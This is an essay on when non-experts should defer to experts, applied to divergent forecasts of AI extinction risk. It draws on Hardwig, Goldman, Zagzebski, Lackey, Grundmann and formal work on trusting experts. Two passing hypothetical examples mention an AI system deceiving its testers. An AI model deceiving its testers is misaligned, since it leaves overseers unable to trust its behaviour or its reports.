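# Deferring to the Wiser Few: Expert Authority as a Basis for Belief about AI Safety

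## What does deferring to the wiser few mean, and why do it?

Deference, in the theory of knowledge, means giving another person's judgement more weight than one's own because that person seems better placed to know. People routinely defer to doctors and car mechanics without much thought. Deference is harder to justify in AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, because the supposed experts contradict one another and nobody can yet check their answers.

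On 9 September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). Three weeks later, in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) interviewed Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta. LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and thinks many of the warnings are overblown. He and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel, with Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technology behind today's AI. A reader with no technical training therefore can't decide between Hinton and LeCun by comparing their credentials.

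Hinton and LeCun disagree about whether the chance of extinction is near 10% or close to zero. The disagreement is narrower than the headlines suggest, because someone who puts the chance at 10% still expects humanity to survive. It is also harder to settle, because ten years of survival would be compatible with either estimate. Hinton himself added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

Philosophers call this reader a novice, someone who cannot assess a question from their own knowledge of its field. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, points out that novices may well have opinions about the question, but not enough confidence in them to judge between rival experts. Hinton and LeCun are candidates for epistemic authority, which belongs to any person or group more likely than you to be right on a given question. Expertise, as Goldman defines it, requires more. An expert must hold a substantial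 body of truths about the field and have the skill to use them to answer new questions, so merely avoiding a few common errors is not enough. Perhaps nobody is an expert in this sense on whether AI will end the human species. Even so, Hinton or LeCun could be more likely to be right than someone who has never trained a model, which is all that deference requires.

The reader also has an independent impression, which is what they would believe before considering other people's opinions. Perhaps the whole idea seems far-fetched to them. Experts have independent impressions too, and sometimes we ask for exactly that. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén gives the example of a patient who asks a doctor for a second opinion. The doctor sets the first doctor's diagnosis aside and reports what the symptoms and test results alone suggest to her, even if she believes something different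 all things considered.

Hinton and LeCun are far from the only people to whom a novice might turn. The main candidates on AI safety are these:

- Academic pioneers, such as Hinton, LeCun and Bengio, whose research made the present systems possible.
- Company leaders and staff, from chief executives such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI to the engineers who train the models.
- Safety researchers, who study how AI systems could go wrong and how to prevent it, some inside the companies and some outside.
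- Forecasters, who put probabilities on future events, among them superforecasters, whose claim to attention is a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects.
- Government institutes, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which examine AI systems on behalf of the state.

The groups overlap. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a joint expert assessment of AI risks. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) lists Jacob Coxon alongside Hinton and Bengio. Coxon spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic before he resigned in September with a public warning.

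Deferring to someone about what to believe is different from obeying their decision. An engineer may halt a training run because her manager tells her to, while still thinking the run is perfectly safe. She is deferring to his rank, whether or not he knows more than she does. This can be a good arrangement, because large projects fall apart if everyone acts on their own view. But people tend to start believing what they were only asked to go along with. A team adopts an assumption to get on with its work, and a year later its members are convinced of it and have forgotten that nobody ever argued for it. A reader who wonders whether Hinton is right has no order to follow and is only deciding what to believe.

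### Why rely on experts at all

The classic defence of deference is Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Hardwig noticed that he believed countless things without having evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He argued that anyone who tried to collect it all would end up with beliefs that were "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested" and therefore irrational.

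The layperson instead has good grounds for thinking that the expert has good grounds. Hardwig held that this can make a belief rational even when the layperson has not done the research, could never learn to do it, cannot judge its merits and perhaps cannot understand it. Denying this has the odd consequence that people become less rational as their society's knowledge grows, because each person can check a smaller share of it.

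Experts also have to rely on one another. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. The equipment took about 50 person-years of work, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups in different places then searched millions of photographs to isolate 47 events of the kind they wanted. No single person could have done all this, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

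Hardwig concluded from this that the layperson may raise objections but must let the expert judge them, and so may have to drop an objection that still seems sound. Many readers will find this too strong. He held that a patient whose doctors disagree should not diagnose himself, even if he has "read up some" first. But Hardwig allowed exceptions that matter a great deal for AI. A layperson can reasonably refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is acting in bad faith, or is covering for colleagues or giving in to pressure from them. These suspicions carry more weight with laypeople than with fellow experts, who can test the argument itself and find the bias. Hardwig also granted that when experts disagree and the layperson has no way to rank them, the layperson must suspend belief or decide on a basis that is admittedly not rational.

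Both exceptions apply to the reader of the autumn news, because the experts are divided and each side doubts the other's motives or judgement. LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and he called Amodei "deluded". Hinton, in a Guardian interview that Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton* summarises, said he believed that Altman and two other technology leaders understand the risks and would rather make money. Hardwig's argument establishes that relying on experts can be rational, but it is little help to this reader without a way to tell which experts to rely on.

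### The ideal of thinking for yourself

An older ideal holds that people should reason for themselves. John Locke wrote in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690) that we may as well hope to see with other men's eyes as to know by their understandings. He thought that adopting other people's opinions makes us no more knowing, even when the opinions happen to be true. He compared them to fairy-money, which is gold in the hand that gives it but turns to leaves and dust when the borrower tries to spend it. Immanuel Kant, in *What is Enlightenment?* (1784; English translation in the Modern History Sourcebook), made the courage to use one's own reason the motto of the age. He mocked the comfort of letting a book understand for us, a pastor be our conscience and a physician choose our diet.

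Neither passage quite condemns the novice who defers. Locke objects that borrowed opinions are not knowledge, but he concedes that they may be true. A voter who wants a sensible estimate of the probability of disaster, and doesn't aim to understand machine learning, could accept all of this and still defer. Kant criticizes dependence that comes from laziness and cowardice, but a reader may be resolute and still lack training. Both have a point about the drawbacks of deference, since people who take their conclusions from others gain little understanding and are badly placed to notice when the others go wrong. Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, describes a tension between two things worth caring about, intellectual autonomy and the love of truth, because the best available way to reach an answer is typically to rely on somebody else's thinking.

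Dellsén defines a person as autonomous about a claim to the extent that other people's attitudes to it do not directly influence the person's own. Autonomous people can still learn from others' evidence and arguments, provided they weigh these themselves. So an autonomous reader may be persuaded by Hinton's reasons, but not by the fact that Hinton finds them convincing. This is not much help to novices, because they cannot weigh the reasons. The ideal of autonomy makes better sense for experts. Dellsén argues that their agreement is a more reliable guide when they have kept some independence from one another, and Hardwig, though sympathetic to deference, insisted that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence.

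The novice still has to find that somebody, a problem Plato raises in the *Charmides*, which W. R. M. Lamb translated in 1927. Socrates and Critias discuss a supposed "science of science", a general skill in telling knowledge from ignorance. If people had this skill, they would do only what they understood and leave the rest to those who knew, and households and cities would run without error. Socrates then asks how anyone with this skill would tell a real doctor from a pretender. They would have to judge whether the man speaks truly and acts rightly in cases of health and disease, which nobody can do without knowing medicine. So only another doctor, who has less need to, can pick out the real one.

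If Socrates is right, deference works only for people who hardly need it. But his argument assumes that the only way to test a doctor is to test the medicine. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime but can still find out whether a witness was there and has good eyesight. He lists five kinds of evidence about experts that a novice might use in a similar way, including their track records and their interests.

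### The argument in five premises

The case for deferring to a wiser few can be set out so that each step is open to attack:

1. Some group is more reliable than you are on this question.
2. You can identify that group.
3. You can learn what its members think.
4. Their agreement is more than copying.
5. Their interests do not bend the views they state.

If all five premises are true, you should give the group's judgement more weight than your own. The argument is only as strong as its weakest premise, and often it is weaker, because doubts add up. If each premise has a 90% chance of being true and the five are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.9^5, or about 59%.

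If the second premise is false, the novice has nobody to defer to, but if the fourth is false, the novice still has some evidence. When a hundred people have all copied one careful thinker, their agreement is worth roughly as much as that thinker's opinion alone.

On AI safety, even the third premise takes some work to establish, though it looks like a formality. Coxon wrote that executives choose phrases that "sound sensible" for the press and admit to more fear in private, International Business Times reported. If he is right, a novice who reads only interviews will misjudge what company leaders think. The problem is milder with Hinton. He says he is not a "catastrophist", and also says in a new documentary that his reputation makes him a spokesman and that he must use it fully for this cause, according to Știrile ProTV. That is not dishonest, but a spokesman chooses what to stress, and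 a listener who wants Hinton's best estimate has to allow for it.

### What one expert's word is worth

Hardwig denied that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are evidence for the claim itself. There is a plain sense in which they are. If a reliable person is more likely to assert something when it is true than when it is false, the assertion counts in its favour, and Bayes' rule tells you by how much. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Write H for the claim and E for the evidence, in this case the expert's saying that H is true:

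$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The left side gives the odds after hearing the expert. The first term on the right is the odds beforehand, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Take an expert who is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. She says "yes" with probability 0.8 if the true answer is yes and with probability 0.2 if it is no, so her "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A novice who began at even odds, 1 to 1, moves to 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%. A novice who began at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, moves to 4 to 9, which is only about 31%. Hearing "yes" from an 80% reliable expert does not make a claim 80% likely unless you began undecided. (On the rival view called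 preemption, by which an authority's belief should replace your own reasons, your starting odds would drop out altogether.)

The words "whichever answer is true" also matter. Imagine a second expert who raises the alarm in 95% of the cases where a danger is real and in 35% of the cases where it is not. On an even mix of cases, he is also right 80% of the time. But his warnings have a likelihood ratio of only about 2.7, because he often gives them when there is no danger. When he says that something is safe, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.65, or 1 to 13, which should reassure a listener considerably. The pattern would be reversed for a habitual optimist. To know how much weight to give a warning from Hinton or a reassurance from LeCun, a novice would therefore need to know how readily each man gives one, as well as how often he is right.

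Suppose both experts were 80% reliable whether the true answer was yes or no, as the first expert was, and they gave opposite answers to the same question. One answer would multiply the novice's odds by 4 and the other would divide them by 4. The novice would be back at their independent impression, which drew on a film plot.

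## How closely should you follow someone you know to be wiser?

Suppose the novice has done the hardest part and found someone who really is more likely to be right. In the calculation with odds, a novice who started at 10% reached only about 31% after the expert said "yes". If the 10% came from a film plot, it seems odd to give it so much weight against the judgment of someone who has studied the question for decades. Some philosophers think the novice should give it no weight at all.

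### Replacing your own reasons

Linda Zagzebski defended this position, preemption, in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). On her view, once you realise that an authority believes something, you should believe it too, and the authority's belief should replace the reasons you already had. She compares this to stopping at a red light. A driver who accepts the authority of the law stops without weighing her hurry or the price of a ticket, although she is still aware of both. Similarly, the novice still remembers the film but no longer treats it as a reason for belief.

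Zagzebski adds that your reason to believe what an authority believes does not depend on what that belief is. If he had believed the opposite, you would have had reason to believe the opposite. Even a thermometer can be an authority in this sense, and perhaps an AI system could be too. You are entitled to follow an authority when you yourself have carefully judged that believing what he believes is more likely to lead you to the truth, or to a belief that will survive your later reflection, than working it out yourself. McMyler, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power*, notes that Zagzebski's first cases concern what an authority believes rather than what he tells people, and the two may differ for a self-described spokesman like Hinton.

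Zagzebski took the idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who developed it to explain political authority. Raz considers a compromise in which you first make up your own mind and then, whenever the authority disagrees, give its answer some extra weight. In the cases where the extra weight changes your mind, you make mistakes as rarely as the authority does, but in the rest you still make them at your old rate. So you become as reliable as the authority only if you defer every time you disagree.

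Suppose the authority gets 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right, you get 70, and your mistakes are unrelated to the authority's. You will disagree on about 34 questions, and the authority will be right on 27 of them. If you keep your own answer in a random half of the disagreements, you will get about 80 questions right, compared with 90 if you always defer.

Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which subjects predict whether the next flash of light will be green or red, when 75% of flashes are green. People tend to guess green about 75% of the time, so they are right in only 62.5% of cases. Rats guess green every time and are right in 75%. She concludes that once we have identified an expert, we should follow the expert's advice "all of the time".

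*Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016) rejects the step from politics to belief because the two kinds of authority differ too much. They certainly differ in one large way, since a government can make it right to drive on the left by ordering everyone to do so, whereas no expert can make an estimate correct by announcing it. But the arithmetic about mistakes doesn't depend on this, so anyone who rejects the step still needs to answer it separately.

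### When the authority says something absurd

In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey imagines a churchgoer who regards her pastor as an authority on morals. He tells her that women are morally inferior to men. She has plenty of evidence against this, but if his word replaces all of it, the rational response is to agree.

Zagzebski anticipated something like this. She says that if your doctor told you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life, you could stop regarding him as an authority, because you are surer that this is too many pills than you are of his competence. Lackey has two replies. Members of cults and white supremacist groups judge their leaders by beliefs they learned from the group, so the absurd claim never makes them doubt the leader. And if you have set aside your own reasons about pills, it is unclear how the advice could seem absurd to you. If you check the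 doctor's advice against what you know, and stop deferring to him if it is bad enough, you are still weighing evidence.

Lackey also answers the argument from arithmetic. You could treat the authority's word as evidence so strong that it always outweighs your own evidence, and you would get the same 90 right answers without discarding anything. You might do better by following the authority except when you know he is wrong. In the example above, you were right in 7 of the 34 disagreements. If you could recognise three of those seven and deferred in all the others, you would score 93, three more than the authority.

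Lackey proposes that we treat experts as advisers. Jurors hear experts from both sides and weigh what they say with the rest of the evidence, without being told that an expert's word settles the matter. A good adviser can also explain her reasoning. Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer purely because a competent colleague told her so in passing. The oncologist may well know that the diagnosis is true, but she can't answer the patient's questions, so she fails him as an expert. Relying on authority alone is also dangerous because people who later lose faith in their authority may find that they have ignored other evidence for years and have nothing to fall back on.

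The adviser model works better for someone who wants to understand a debate than for someone who wants the answer. Lackey says that even if she cannot tell which of two experts is more reliable, she can tell which one explains the issues more clearly and listens better. That is true, but an expert who explains clearly and listens well can still be badly wrong about the chance of human extinction.

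Grundmann defends preemption more carefully in *Preemptive Authority*, building on work with Jan Constantin. He agrees with Lackey that Zagzebski's answer about the pills fails, because a reason with no weight cannot overturn anything, however vivid it seems. But he sees nothing mysterious in reasons losing their weight. If some objects look red to you and a trustworthy colleague tells you they are under a red light, the way they look no longer gives you a reason to think they are red, and looking again won't help. Philosophers call the colleague's report an undercutting defeater, a reason that shows that other evidence doesn't support what it seemed to support.

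Expert opinion works the same way, according to Grundmann. He imagines a pupil, Sara, who learns that Einstein discovered that two events need not be either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise, but Einstein had everyday experience too and was much better at judging what it showed. If Sara adjusts his conclusion to fit her experience, she will probably move away from the most rational view of the evidence, by either counting something twice or weighing it badly.

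Grundmann's version of preemption applies only under three conditions. The novice must have no reason to think that:

- she has relevant evidence that the expert lacks;
- the expert's judgement draws on matters outside the expert's field;
- equally rational people could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

Even then, the novice sets aside only her reasons from within the expert's field. The patient can still reason that she would have heard of it if doctors prescribed 4,000 pills an hour, so most doctors must disagree with hers. Grundmann goes through eight absurd judgements and finds that a layperson can reject six of them on grounds like this. The pills and the pastor are still a problem if the listener lives in an isolated community and can't learn what other doctors or moral authorities think. Grundmann accepts that she should then believe the doctor or the pastor, and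 correctly points out that a rational belief can be false.

He also answers Lackey's question about how the advice could seem absurd at all. The listener still has the old reasons in mind, and they still make the advice seem absurd, just as the objects still look red to someone who knows about the lighting. This feeling of absurdity is a poor guide when an expert is speaking. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a player picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car, and the host then opens another door that he knows does not hide the car. About 85% of people refuse to switch to the remaining door, although switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds.

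Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade does not fit Grundmann's conditions well. Hinton's field is neural networks, but the estimate also depends on how companies, armies and governments will behave. LeCun knows much the same science and disagrees with him completely, which is some reason to think rational people can differ here. So even on Grundmann's view, a novice need not set aside all her own reasons about extinction and defer to Hinton. Grundmann's view applies much better to a narrow technical question, such as whether a given training method will work.

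### Weighing all the evidence

The rival position is the total evidence view. Applied to authorities, it treats the authority's belief as strong evidence to be weighed with all the rest. Lackey's adviser model and the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule are both versions of it. In *How to Respond Rationally to Peer Disagreement*, Grundmann criticises the view as an account of disagreement between equals.

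One danger of this view is double counting. Suppose you read a news story about an AI system that deceived its testers, and the story by itself would double your odds that some claim about AI is true. An expert who knows the story and much else puts the claim at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. If you start from her 30% and double the odds because of the story, you get 6 to 7, or about 46%, but you have counted the story twice because her estimate already takes it into account.

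But a careful supporter of the total evidence view would not do this. The total evidence includes the fact that the expert already knew the story, so the story gives you no reason to move from her 30%. If she has all your evidence and handles it better than you do, both views tell you to believe what she believes. They differ over what to do when you suspect that you know something she doesn't, or that she has made a mistake. Even here the two sides are closer than their slogans suggest, because some defenders of preemption allow for disagreement. Grundmann's conditions allow for the first suspicion. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a narrower form of preemption and also allows rational disagreement with authorities in a limited range of cases.

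Jäger and Grundmann still disagree about what to do when the expert confirms what you already thought. Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) finds preemption especially problematic here, since it seems wasteful to drop good reasons because an authority has reached the same conclusion. Grundmann replies that relying on the expert is still safer, because a novice who reads the evidence correctly may have been lucky.

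### Experts who doubt themselves

An expert who doubts her own judgement, as Hinton does about his 10%, causes trouble for the standard mathematical account of deference, a principle called Reflection:

$$\pi(\,\cdot \mid P = \rho) = \rho$$

Here π stands for your probabilities, P for the expert's probabilities, whatever they turn out to be, and ρ for one particular set she might have. Under this rule, if you learn that the expert's probabilities are ρ, you should adopt ρ as your own, which seems to be what deferring means. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why the rule cannot work if the expert might be modest, here meaning less than certain that her opinions are the ones to defer to.

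Their simplest example has two possible worlds. In our version, Anna is the better judge of AI risk in one world and Ben is in the other, and "the expert" means whichever of them is the better judge. You have no idea which world you are in, so you give each a 50% chance. Anna is 90% sure that she is the better judge, and Ben is 80% sure that he is.

| | Probability that Anna is the better judge | Probability that Ben is the better judge |
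|---|---|---|
| You | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The expert, if it is Anna | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The expert, if it is Ben | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Now suppose you learn that the expert's probabilities are the ones in the second row. Only Anna has those probabilities, so she must be the expert, and the laws of probability require you to raise your probability that she is the better judge to 1. But under Reflection, it should be 0.9. The same conflict arises with any expert who isn't certain of being the expert.

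A popular fix, New Reflection, is to adopt the opinions the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert. Anna would then be certain too, so the conflict disappears. But New Reflection is far too permissive. Suppose that Anna and Ben each thought it 80% likely that the other was the better judge. Whichever of them was the expert would then favour the wrong answer, and you would know this in advance. Under New Reflection, you could still count as deferring to that expert.

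Dorst and colleagues propose a principle between these two, which they call Total Trust:

$$E_\pi\big(X \mid E(X) \ge t\big) \ge t$$

X is any quantity you might want to estimate, and E(X) is the expert's estimate of it. The left side is your own estimate once you learn that hers is at least t, and it should also be at least t. It follows that if her estimate is at most t, yours should be at most t. Probabilities are a special case, in which X is 1 if a claim is true and 0 if it is false.

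Total Trust holds for Anna and Ben. The expert gives the claim that Anna is the better judge a probability of either 0.9 or 0.2. If you learn only that this probability is at least 0.2, you have learned nothing, and your own stays at 0.5, which is high enough. If you learn that it is at least some higher number, the expert must be Anna, so your probability rises to 1, which is also high enough. Total Trust also holds for the claim about Ben, and for any other quantity that depends on which of them is better.

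Total Trust holds exactly when, for every decision you could face, you would rather let the expert decide for you than decide yourself. She would use her own probabilities but pursue your goals. Suppose you win a dollar for naming the better judge, Anna or Ben, and lose a dollar for naming the wrong one. If you choose for yourself, you expect to break even. If you let the expert choose, you are sure to win, because Anna and Ben would each name themselves.

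One half of the proof is easy to follow. Suppose Total Trust fails for some gamble, so that if you learned the expert values it at $100 or more, you would still value it at only $90. You can have either the gamble or $95 in cash. We can assume that the expert never values the gamble between $95 and $100. If she chooses for you, she will take the gamble exactly when she values it at $100 or more, and in those cases you would expect it to be worth only $90. You would therefore expect to do better by taking the cash yourself.

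Dorst and colleagues also prove that you totally trust an expert exactly when you expect her estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if people who want the best expected score should report their honest estimates. Squared error is a familiar example. Under it, your 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25 whether the better judge is Anna or Ben. The expert's penalty is 0.01 if she is Anna and 0.04 if he is Ben, so you expect the expert to be more accurate. The theorem requires scoring rules that cover estimates of any quantity, including what a gamble will pay. If they cover only the probabilities of individual claims, the result is a weaker principle, Simple Trust. Expecting her to do better on squared error alone for such claims doesn't guarantee even Simple Trust.

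Most real experts are worth following on some questions only, and there Total Trust can come apart from Reflection even if the expert has no doubts about herself. Consider another example from Dorst and colleagues, with four equally likely scenarios:

1. The claim is true and the expert is certain of it.
2. The claim is true and she gives it 60%.
3. The claim is false and she gives it 60%.
4. The claim is false and she is certain that it is false.

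When she gives the claim a 60% chance, it is true only half the time, so she is overconfident and you should not copy her number. But you should still let her place your bets. For example, a ticket might cost 55 cents and pay a dollar if the claim is true. You would refuse it because you put the claim at 50%. She would buy it in the first three scenarios, gaining 45 cents twice and losing 55 cents once, for an average gain of about 9 cents over all four. *Local Trust*, an online essay on the same theory, reaches a similar conclusion about an expert who is overconfident when she says 75%.

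These examples also qualify Raz's argument. A person who learns that the expert gives a probability of 0.9 to Anna being the expert, and who then moves to 1, has deferred fully and ends up closer to the truth than the expert. She can do this because she has learned that Anna is the expert, which Anna herself did not know for certain. Copying an expert's opinion is best only when it already takes account of everything you know, including what you know about the expert. Hinton's admission that nobody can estimate the risk is therefore no reason to ignore him, but a reader who trusts him need not settle on exactly 10%.

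### How modest should a follower be?

Outside academic philosophy, "epistemic modesty" usually refers to the follower's humility rather than the expert's. Gregory Lewis defended a strong form of it in *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017), arguing that in most cases you should give almost no weight to the view you personally find most persuasive and should adopt something close to an idealised consensus of experts. If two equally capable people disagree, an outsider with nothing else to go on would not favour either of them. Lewis sees no reason why being one of the two should change this. The case for giving way is stronger if the person who disagrees with you is better informed, or if there are many such people.

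Lewis wants people to keep thinking for themselves. He distinguishes a person's independent impression, or how things look "by my lights", from what that person believes all things considered. People can keep arguing from their own impressions while acting on the consensus.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, attacked this kind of modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He argued that institutions full of capable people can still get things wrong, because the decision-makers may gain nothing by getting them right or may have no way to learn what others know. In his main example, he sided with economists who thought the Bank of Japan's monetary policy was far too tight, and he took Japan's growth after the bank changed course as a sign that they had been right. He also described his wife's winter depression. After the standard treatment had failed,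 he tried far more artificial light than the usual light boxes give. It worked for her, although one case cannot show that it would work for others.

Yudkowsky's advice is less bold than it sounds. He thought that a person might improve on all of civilisation's knowledge at most twice in a lifetime, after years of effort. He expected people to have far more chances to take sides in a dispute between experts. He did this with the Bank of Japan, where he sided with some economists against others rather than inventing his own monetary theory.

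So Lewis and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about whether people can recognise the cases in which they should trust their own judgment. Raz and Lackey disagreed about the same thing. In the example with 34 disagreements, the novice was right in only 7, and holding out makes her more accurate only if more than half of the disagreements she picks come from those 7. A defender of modesty will point out that people who hold out wrongly also feel sure that they have picked well. The best way to test whether someone picks well is to record how often they turn out to be right on questions that get answers. Yudkowsky could compare his view of the Bank of Japan with a few years of growth figures, but someone who rejects Hinton's view about extinction has no such check.

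## How can a non-expert tell who is wiser about AI?

A reader deciding whether to trust Hinton or LeCun on whether AI will cause human extinction can't wait to see who was right. The reader faces what Goldman calls the novice/expert problem of how people who don't know a field can tell which of two rival experts to trust. An expert can judge another by comparing the other's views with her own, but novices can't, so they have to look for evidence about the experts themselves.

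Goldman separates two kinds of statement that an expert might make. Esoteric statements belong to the expert's field, and a novice cannot tell whether they are true. Exoteric statements are ones that anyone can check. If a researcher argues that a language model has learned to deceive its testers, her account of the model's inner workings is esoteric. Whether she works for the company that built it is exoteric. Goldman hopes that novices can use facts they can check as evidence about claims they can't, and he lists five places to look:

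1. **Arguments.** Does one expert answer the other's objections and get no answer to her own?
2. **Agreement.** Which side do other experts take?
3. **Appraisals and credentials.** What do people who are able to judge experts think of these two?
4. **Interests and biases.** Does either expert have something to gain from a particular answer?
5. **Track record.** How often has each of them been right before?

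### What a novice can check

Novices watching a debate usually can't judge the evidence, but they can notice when one speaker answers every point while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman takes this as a sign, though not proof, that the first speaker knows more. Quick and smooth answers are a much weaker sign, since people can rehearse them. On AI safety, a novice can find the argument that worries Hinton most and see whether LeCun addresses it.

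Experts' concessions are even more useful. The online essay *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, by a doctoral researcher on the subject, treats it as fairly strong evidence when experts grant an important point to the other side. The researcher found that many sceptics about AI risk accept many of the individual claims used to argue for it. People rarely concede a point just to win a debate, and a novice can often recognise a concession without following the technical argument.

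To gauge agreement among experts, a novice can count the signatures on an open letter about AI and see where the signatories work. But followers who believe whatever a guru says add no evidence beyond the guru's own word, and a letter seldom shows how each signatory reached their view. Goldman therefore allows that a small group of experts can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and think more independently.

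Goldman regards credentials as another form of agreement. A university awards a degree when its examiners think the student has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. The degree is therefore only as good as the examiners' judgement, and it covers only what they examined. The Turing Award shows that computer scientists think highly of Hinton's and LeCun's work on neural networks. No comparable body examines people on whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

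An expert's interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice can see why that matters without understanding oncology, and can similarly look up who employs an AI researcher, who funds her and whether she owns shares in an AI company. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder to spot, because there may be no unbiased colleague to compare her with.

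Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of all. Novices can use them, even though marking an expert's old answers seems to take an expert, because anyone can later check some statements that only experts could assess when they were made. In Goldman's example, someone predicts an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Hardly anyone alive in 2001 could tell whether this was true, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see for themselves. If the same person repeatedly gets predictions like this right, novices can infer that she has some method they lack, even if they have no idea what it is. They can then extend some trust to the people she has trained or recommends.

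A good record can still be luck. Someone who guesses the answers to ten yes-or-no questions has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting them all right, so if a thousand commentators guess, we should expect about one of them to get a perfect score. It is safer to choose the expert before checking the record, and to prefer questions with many possible answers, such as the date of an eclipse. On AI safety, the nearest equivalent is a prediction that a system will be able to do some specific task by a given month. A correct prediction of human extinction could not help us identify a good forecaster, because nobody would be left to check it.

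### Does it take an expert to choose an expert?

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that Goldman's five criteria pick out features that matter, but argues that novices can't apply them to a real dispute without the expertise they lack. Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when experts pass judgement on questions outside their own field, such as when a virologist decides whether lockdowns did more good than harm. We are rightly wary of people who do this. Levy argues that a novice, who has even less training, is also trespassing when deciding between two virologists.

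He objects to each criterion in turn. Well-prepared debaters will outshine genuine experts unless the experts are also good at debating. Scientists have to rely on one another constantly, so an outsider who sees them agree cannot tell healthy reliance from groupthink. Lasting disputes have people with excellent credentials on both sides. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, sided with the people who spread doubt about climate change. When critics accuse climate sceptics of being motivated by money, the sceptics reply that climate scientists need grants and prestige. Even track records can be in dispute. One study linked the 2008 recession to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in developed countries, while other research suggests that deaths from all causes tend to fall in a recession. Novices can't check predictions about an event if experts disagree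 about what happened.

Levy concludes that people use the criteria only to extend trust they already have. Two readers can both apply the credentials test to Hinton and disagree about whether to listen to him, because one respects the Nobel committee and the other thinks it follows fashion. So Levy sees little point in giving novices better advice and would rather improve the conditions in which they decide whom to trust. When societies grew too large for buyers to know their sellers, trade associations and stock exchanges partly replaced personal reputation. Levy wants something similar for knowledge, with reliable news sources reaching more people and widely trusted institutions endorsing well-tested claims. He admits that this would be hard to do without giving governments or companies too much power.

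Goldman asked whether a novice could be justified in trusting one expert somewhat more than another. Weak evidence is enough for that, even though Levy is right that the five criteria will not settle a long-running dispute. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 raises a novice's confidence in an expert from 50% to 60%. Levy could answer that a novice doesn't know whether the ratio is above 1, because the smoother debater may be the one with something to hide. This is a good answer when the evidence is a debate or a list of signatures.

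Levy's argument is less convincing for track records. He thinks that if a record were clear enough to help us, we would usually have used it already and the dispute would be over. This may well be true of climate change, which people have argued about for decades. In AI, new predictions can be checked every few months, and nobody has had time to use a result that arrived last week. So Goldman's track-record test holds up best, at least where both sides agreed beforehand on what would count as being right. The other four tests can still alert a novice to an obviously bad source, as Levy accepts, but they can't do much to help a novice choose between Hinton and LeCun.

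### Is there any expertise to find?

All five tests assume that some people know the answer better than others. Goldman distinguishes a field's main questions from secondary questions about the state of the evidence and what leading researchers make of it. Someone who has mastered only the secondary questions is an expert in a weak sense and may still be wrong about the main ones. Many people are experts on AI catastrophe in this weak sense and can explain who believes what, and why. Someone can be an expert in the strong sense only if there has been some way to learn the answers to the main questions.

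Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when we should trust a professional's intuition. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how often intuition fails, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made excellent decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree and found that they mostly didn't. They concluded that skilled intuition needs two conditions:

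- The environment must be regular, so that there are signs that reliably go with particular outcomes.
- The person must have had enough practice to learn those signs, with feedback that is quick and clear.

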